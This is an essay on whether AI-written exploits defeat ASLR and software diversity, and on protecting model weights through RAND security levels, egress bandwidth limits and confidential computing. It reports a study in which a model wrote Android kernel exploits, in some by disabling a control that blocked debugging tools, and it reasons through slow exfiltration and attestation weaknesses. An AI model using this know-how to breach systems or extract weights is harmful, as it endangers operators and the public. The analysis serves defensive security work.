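An attacker may be able to predict the addresses an exploit needs even when ASLR is on. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol public fixes for Linux flaws and asked it to attack Android phones that had not yet received them. The model reproduced 38 flaws and wrote 17 working exploits. The researchers described the goal and the tools but gave it no advice on exploitation.

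Kernel ASLR was enabled on these devices but had already failed. Project Zero's *Defeating KASLR by doing nothing at all* (2025) explains that Linux on 64-bit Arm processors no longer randomises the region through which the kernel reaches physical memory, so some important kernel data was at a predictable address. In five exploits, the model disabled a security control that blocked debugging tools, then used those tools to locate the remaining data it needed.

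The median successful exploit took 14.3 hours of the model's working time and cost $321. Including failures and the initial screening, the cost was $1,692 per successful exploit. In ten fresh starts per exploit, the median success rate was 90%. Because kernel ASLR offered little resistance in these cases, the figures are almost no guide to the cost of defeating a sound random layout.

Shehada and Qian also asked the model to adapt each exploit to two other kernel versions, and all 34 attempts succeeded. The median cost was about $12 for a newer version of the same branch and $33 for a neighbouring branch. Differences between public releases, another form of software diversity, therefore protect very little against an attacker who can pay a model to adapt its exploits.

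But the model had the source code of each new version and a copy to practise on. If an operator privately randomises the code of each server, the attacker has no such copy, and would have to discover the arrangement through a leak or use an attack that does not depend on it.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) concludes that exploiting complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still requires human expertise at critical steps. The researchers had to explain to their AI agent how Linux arranges certain memory before it could complete an exploit. This example concerns arranging objects in memory rather than finding a random address, so it does not show whether models need help defeating ASLR.

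### Labour and probability

A defence can make an attacker do more work or make the attack depend on luck. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that mainly make exploitation tedious, and they list kernel ASLR among the "hard barriers" that remain important. Their results only partly support that classification, because Mythos Preview repeatedly got past kernel ASLR by finding a second flaw, and AI makes finding flaws easier.

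If a server restarts once a minute with a new memory layout, an attacker needs about 510 years on average to guess 28 randomised bits, however capable their AI model is. The model can help only by finding a leak that reveals the layout, or an attack that requires guessing fewer bits.

The table shows how quickly a leak overrides this limit. It assumes that an attacker has a working overflow and 1,000 tries against a layout that changes each time, and that any leak reveals the whole layout.

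| Chance that the attacker has a leak | Success with 16 bits | Success with 28 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 50% |

Extra entropy makes an enormous difference in the first row and almost none in the last. In the last case, an attacker's chance of success depends mostly on whether the program contains a leak that the attacker can find. AI increases that chance only if such a leak exists.

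An attacker can also spread the cost of finding a leak over many targets. They can search a private copy of an open-source server without alerting anyone. If the search costs $20,000 and the leak works on 10,000 servers, that is $2 per server. Guessing has to start again on each server, and every wrong guess may cause a visible crash.

ASLR is therefore best regarded as a limit on an exploit's chance of success that an attacker can remove with enough effort. An attacker who can already run code on the machine needed little effort even before AI, because side channels reveal the kernel's location. Remote attackers have fewer ways to obtain an address, and ASLR should remain useful against them. But vLLM leaked an address in an ordinary error message, and an attacker could easily have a model check every new release for similar leaks.

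### Using the same models for repair

Defenders can run that search too, with the advantage that they can do it before a release. Once they remove a leak, attackers must again guess the memory layout from scratch on every server that installs the update, provided no other leak remains. Testing for leaked addresses is also easy to automate, because a program can check whether a reply contains an address from its own memory layout.

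If a server has three leaks and a defender's model finds each with 90% probability, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The attacker still has to find a missed leak, and a similar model may well overlook it for the same reason. A defender with early access to a better model has an advantage, though it could be temporary. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months of May 2026.

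There is good evidence that models can find flaws for defenders. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier Claude model sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs, all of them real. Human experts agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that two of its GPT-5.6 models found and documented flaws better than a specialised predecessor.

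Models can also find problems unrelated to memory. Engineers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of their own research platform, and fixed several. AISI does not appear to have published an experiment comparing AI-written exploits with ASLR on and off.

Developers fix flaws more slowly than AI systems find them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model needed hours to exploit newly disclosed flaws, a task that used to take weeks. In Shehada and Qian's study, fixes that reached Google's Pixel phones took a median of 181 days. Operators of inference servers can update much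 sooner because they don't have to wait for a phone manufacturer, but even weekly updates could give an attacker several days to exploit a flaw.

Models might also make it affordable to rewrite vulnerable components, such as media decoders, in a memory-safe language. But there is much less evidence for this than for their ability to find bugs, and none of these studies measured how accurately a model can translate a C or C++ library.

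A memory-safe language does not rule out every memory error, as the Ollama case also showed. Mythos Preview found an out-of-bounds write in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Virtual machine monitors separate customers' virtual machines in the cloud, and they have to include some code that handles memory directly. The flaw was in that code. The model could not turn it into a working exploit.

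## Security levels for weights and limits on outgoing data

If AI makes working exploits easier to develop, a company with valuable weights needs defences that still work after an intruder gets into a server. It can limit how fast data leaves the machines that store the weights, and it can encrypt the weights so that only approved software can decrypt them. The main guidance on protecting weights focuses far more on these two measures than on randomised software.

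### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the type of attacker a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget up to | Some of the measures added for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Encryption, access logs |
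| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights only on servers, managed keys |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | Access only through interfaces that hinder copying |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in routine operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
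| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | An isolated network or special tamper-proof hardware |

The security levels are based on interviews with about 30 experts, not on tests. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

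The budgets may already be out of date. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. The median Android exploit in Shehada and Qian's study was already within the amateur's budget, not counting failed attempts.

RAND's measures for the five levels do not name ASLR, software diversity or memory-safe languages. The closest is an SL1 requirement for "CPU anti-exploitation features", which make some memory-corruption flaws harder to exploit. SL2 also includes following a US government framework for secure software development, which may bring in such techniques indirectly. RAND gives the best-known form of code reuse as an example of how attackers run unauthorised code, so the omission probably reflects its priorities, and the fact that operating systems already switch ASLR on, rather than unfamiliarity with the attack.

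RAND prefers to reduce the amount of code that can reach the weights. At SL3, that code should offer only simple kinds of access and use as little outside software as possible. At SL4, only vetted programs may run, and RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. vLLM, which has 244 compiled libraries, would be hard to vet.

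The higher levels also require independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to hold even if all the others fail. ASLR is unlikely to count as one, because a single leaked address can defeat it.

RAND takes side channels more seriously, though its experts disagreed widely about them. Many thought there were too many weights for an attacker to extract them all this way, which fits the slow progress in recovering weights from a GPU's emissions. But an attacker could steal the decryption key, which at 256 bits is about 31 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights.

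SL4 bars untrusted devices from the room where the weights are. SL5 adds random noise and delays to external connections, and requires that calculation time not depend on the weights' values. This timing requirement is a sounder defence than noise, though a dense model already largely meets it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists hardening AI chips against side channels among the research areas that governments should fund because others have neglected them.

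The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) turns RAND's outline of the highest security level into detailed requirements. It adapts a general US government catalogue of security controls to AI data centres and aims for protection against the strongest states by 2028 or 2029. Its 43 controls concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead.

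### Why the size of the weights helps

Someone stealing model weights has to copy a great deal of data. Copying one terabyte takes about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second, but about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second. A limit on outgoing data can therefore give the defender days rather than hours to notice the theft.

A limit on outgoing data works however the intruder got in, even if an AI model wrote the exploits. It has to be enforced outside the compromised machine, because an intruder with administrator rights could switch off a limit that runs on that machine. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through cables with limited bandwidth, which an exploit cannot increase.

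In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against sophisticated non-state attackers. It also announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected eventually to set limits so low that an intruder would have great difficulty removing the weights undetected, even after compromising much of its network. For this work, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

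The bandwidth limits were one of more than 100 controls, which also include a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the bandwidth limit and reports no test of it against a simulated theft, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take. In its fuller report, Anthropic reserves the right to change the measures as it learns more, or to turn them off for a model that does not need them, so the 2025 description may no longer match its systems in October 2026.

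### Smaller copies and slower thieves

A thief could use a compressed or partial copy of the weights. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND points out that models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, which cuts a terabyte to 250 gigabytes. RAND also says that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities if the model consists of many experts. A quarter of the 4-bit copy is 62.5 gigabytes.

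The table applies several limits to these sizes. The last three use RAND's example figures and assume the thief can use the whole allowance.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy, 1 TB | 4-bit copy, 250 GB | Quarter of the 4-bit copy, 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB a second | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 MB a second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days | 17 hours |
| 50 GB a month (SL5) | 20 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |
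| 5% of the weights' size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 1% of the weights' size a year (SL3) | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |

The levels are cumulative, so the SL4 limit still applies at SL5. The SL5 limit covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and paper, and several people must approve each removal. The SL3 limit applies only to interfaces through which authorised staff run their own code on the weights.

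RAND advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look. Individual allowances can easily exceed the overall limit, as RAND's own SL3 example shows. It suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size a year, but also proposes that each approved researcher could have 1 gigabyte of output a month. For a one-terabyte model, one researcher's allowance is already 1.2% a year, and the possible maximum of 50 accounts could together remove 60% a year.

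Strict limits are also hard to combine with a public service. The SL4 figure limits output from a one-terabyte model to about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At four bytes of text per token, that is 400 tokens a second, enough for eight customers who each receive 50. A busy data centre would need a far higher limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought it both ineffective and very disruptive. The calculation supports the sceptics on public services, but not on research machines, which need to send out much less.

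A higher limit leaves room for slow theft. Suppose a data centre sends out 1 megabyte of replies a second and an intruder adds 1% to that. Few alarms would detect such a small increase, and the intruder would have sent out the whole 62.5-gigabyte copy in 72 days. The full terabyte would take more than three years, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model.

An intruder can finish a slow theft sooner if several sites hold copies of the weights. If 20 sites each hold a copy and each obeys the 5% limit, an intruder in all of them could take a different 5% from each and have the whole terabyte within a year. A company therefore has to track the total outgoing data across all its sites as well as checking each one.

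Inspecting outgoing data is a useful addition to limiting its volume. At RAND's SL4, all traffic goes through specialised hardware that accepts only simple requests to the model. An intruder who controls the worker could still extract the weights by hiding pieces of them in ordinary-looking replies, but only very slowly.

### What a bandwidth limit does not protect

An intruder can use the model on the company's servers without stealing the weights. The SL4 limit for a one-terabyte model is 50 gigabytes of outgoing data a year, or about 12.5 billion tokens of text. That is plenty for someone who wants help with a cyberattack, and an attacker could also train an imitation on the replies. Such use is less serious than theft in one respect, because the company can cut off the intruder once it notices but cannot recall a stolen copy.

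Size does not protect smaller secrets either. An adapter with 4 million two-byte weights takes up 8 megabytes and would leave in eight seconds at 1 megabyte a second. Customers' prompts and decryption keys are smaller still. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can convey some research ideas, so an attacker may not need a network to obtain them.

### Weights that only approved software can open

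Encryption on disk does not help much if the intruder can read the key. Confidential computing makes release of the key depend on attestation, a signed report from the processor of which software it has loaded.

When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of its initial software. Changing one bit of the software would change the hash. The processor uses a secret key built into the chip to sign a statement containing the hash and a fresh random number from whoever requested it. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement. The GPU provides a similar statement about its firmware and settings. A separate key server compares both statements with a list of approved values. If they match, it sends the key for the weights in a form that only the protected machine can read.

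An attacker who compromises the host, for example by gaining root access as in the Rowhammer attacks, can then steal much less. Confidential computing already prevents the host from reading the protected machine's memory, and the weights file is now useless without the key.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND's SL4 requires that the protected environment resist physical attacks, that the key to the weights be created there and never leave, and that only audited, signed code run there. That code must decrypt the weights, run the model and output only the reply.

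The third condition is the hardest for an ordinary inference server to meet. Attestation shows which program started but not what an intruder has done to it since. The malicious video would have worked just as well against a vulnerable vLLM server inside a protected machine. The hash would still have matched, because the approved software contained the flaw.

Decoding media outside the protected machine would have kept that intruder out. A small monitor with sole control of the GPU, like GIFT's, would have kept the intruder away from the weights. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic also treats the build environment for the protected software as part of the system. If an attacker tampers with the software before the company approves it, the altered software still gets a valid hash.

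Side channels remain open as well, as Jo and colleagues' attack on a TDX-protected machine showed.

Physical attacks can undermine attestation. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against them. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on server processors with DDR5 memory. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between processor and memory, and recovered keys that sign attestation statements. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one and ask the key server for the weights. Someone must first install the equipment in a server, so guards and locked racks are still an important defence.

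### Diversified software and known hashes

Software diversity makes copies of a program differ, but attestation depends on them being identical. Diversity also conflicts with simpler checks. RAND's SL3 requires frequent comparison of security software with a "gold image", a protected reference copy, and treats any mismatch as a possible break-in. If an operator compiled each of 1,000 replicas differently, 999 of them would fail this check. Anthropic's list of programs allowed to run would have the same problem if it identifies them by their hashes.

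Ordinary ASLR does not conflict with hash checks, because the processor or the checking software hashes the original file or memory image before the operating system chooses random addresses. Inside a protected virtual machine, the random numbers should come from the processor, because a malicious host could supply predictable ones.

Finer diversity could also be added after the processor calculates the hash. All replicas would start from one approved file containing a small randomiser, which would reorder the functions once the hash had been calculated. The key server would need only one approved hash, and reviewers would have only one program to audit. However, the program must be able to rewrite its own code, and an intruder could use that ability to add new code. The randomiser should therefore run once, before the server accepts any requests, and then make the code read-only.

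Systems that keep moving code while the program runs cannot lock it in this way. They would trigger false alarms in any tool that checks the code in memory against a fixed hash, though the original attestation would remain valid. The tool would need the current layout to undo the shuffling, so an attacker could find the layout there too.

Alternatively, the operator could build a different file for each replica and add each file's hash to the approved list. The list would stay small, since 1,000 replicas with a new release every week would need 52,000 hashes a year, or less than 2 megabytes. It would be harder to confirm that every file is a faithful version of the audited program. An auditor could check this by rebuilding each file from the source code and the random seed used to diversify it, provided the compiler always produces the same output from the same inputs.

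A file's hash can also reveal its layout. Suppose the diversifying compiler can produce 2^28 versions of a program and an attacker has the same compiler. The attacker can generate the versions on their own machines and compare each hash with the one in the attestation statement. At 1,000 versions a second, this takes at most about three days. The attacker doesn't need to contact the server, so the search causes no crashes that the operator could notice. Adding a secret 128-bit random value to each file would prevent the search, because the attacker could no longer reproduce the hash, but the auditor would need that value and would have to keep it secret.

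The simplest arrangement is for the build system to sign every version and the key server to accept any file with a valid signature, instead of checking the file's hash. A valid signature proves only who built the file, so an attacker who steals the signing key can approve their own software. An attacker can also present an old signed version with a known flaw, unless the key server checks the version number.

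For most inference servers, randomising after measurement looks best, because it needs no extra builds and the measured hash reveals nothing about the final layout. The same order might work for GPU programs distributed in CUDA's intermediate language, since the protected machine could randomise them during translation. NVIDIA's precompiled libraries would be harder to randomise, because an operator would need a tool that can safely rearrange compiled GPU code.
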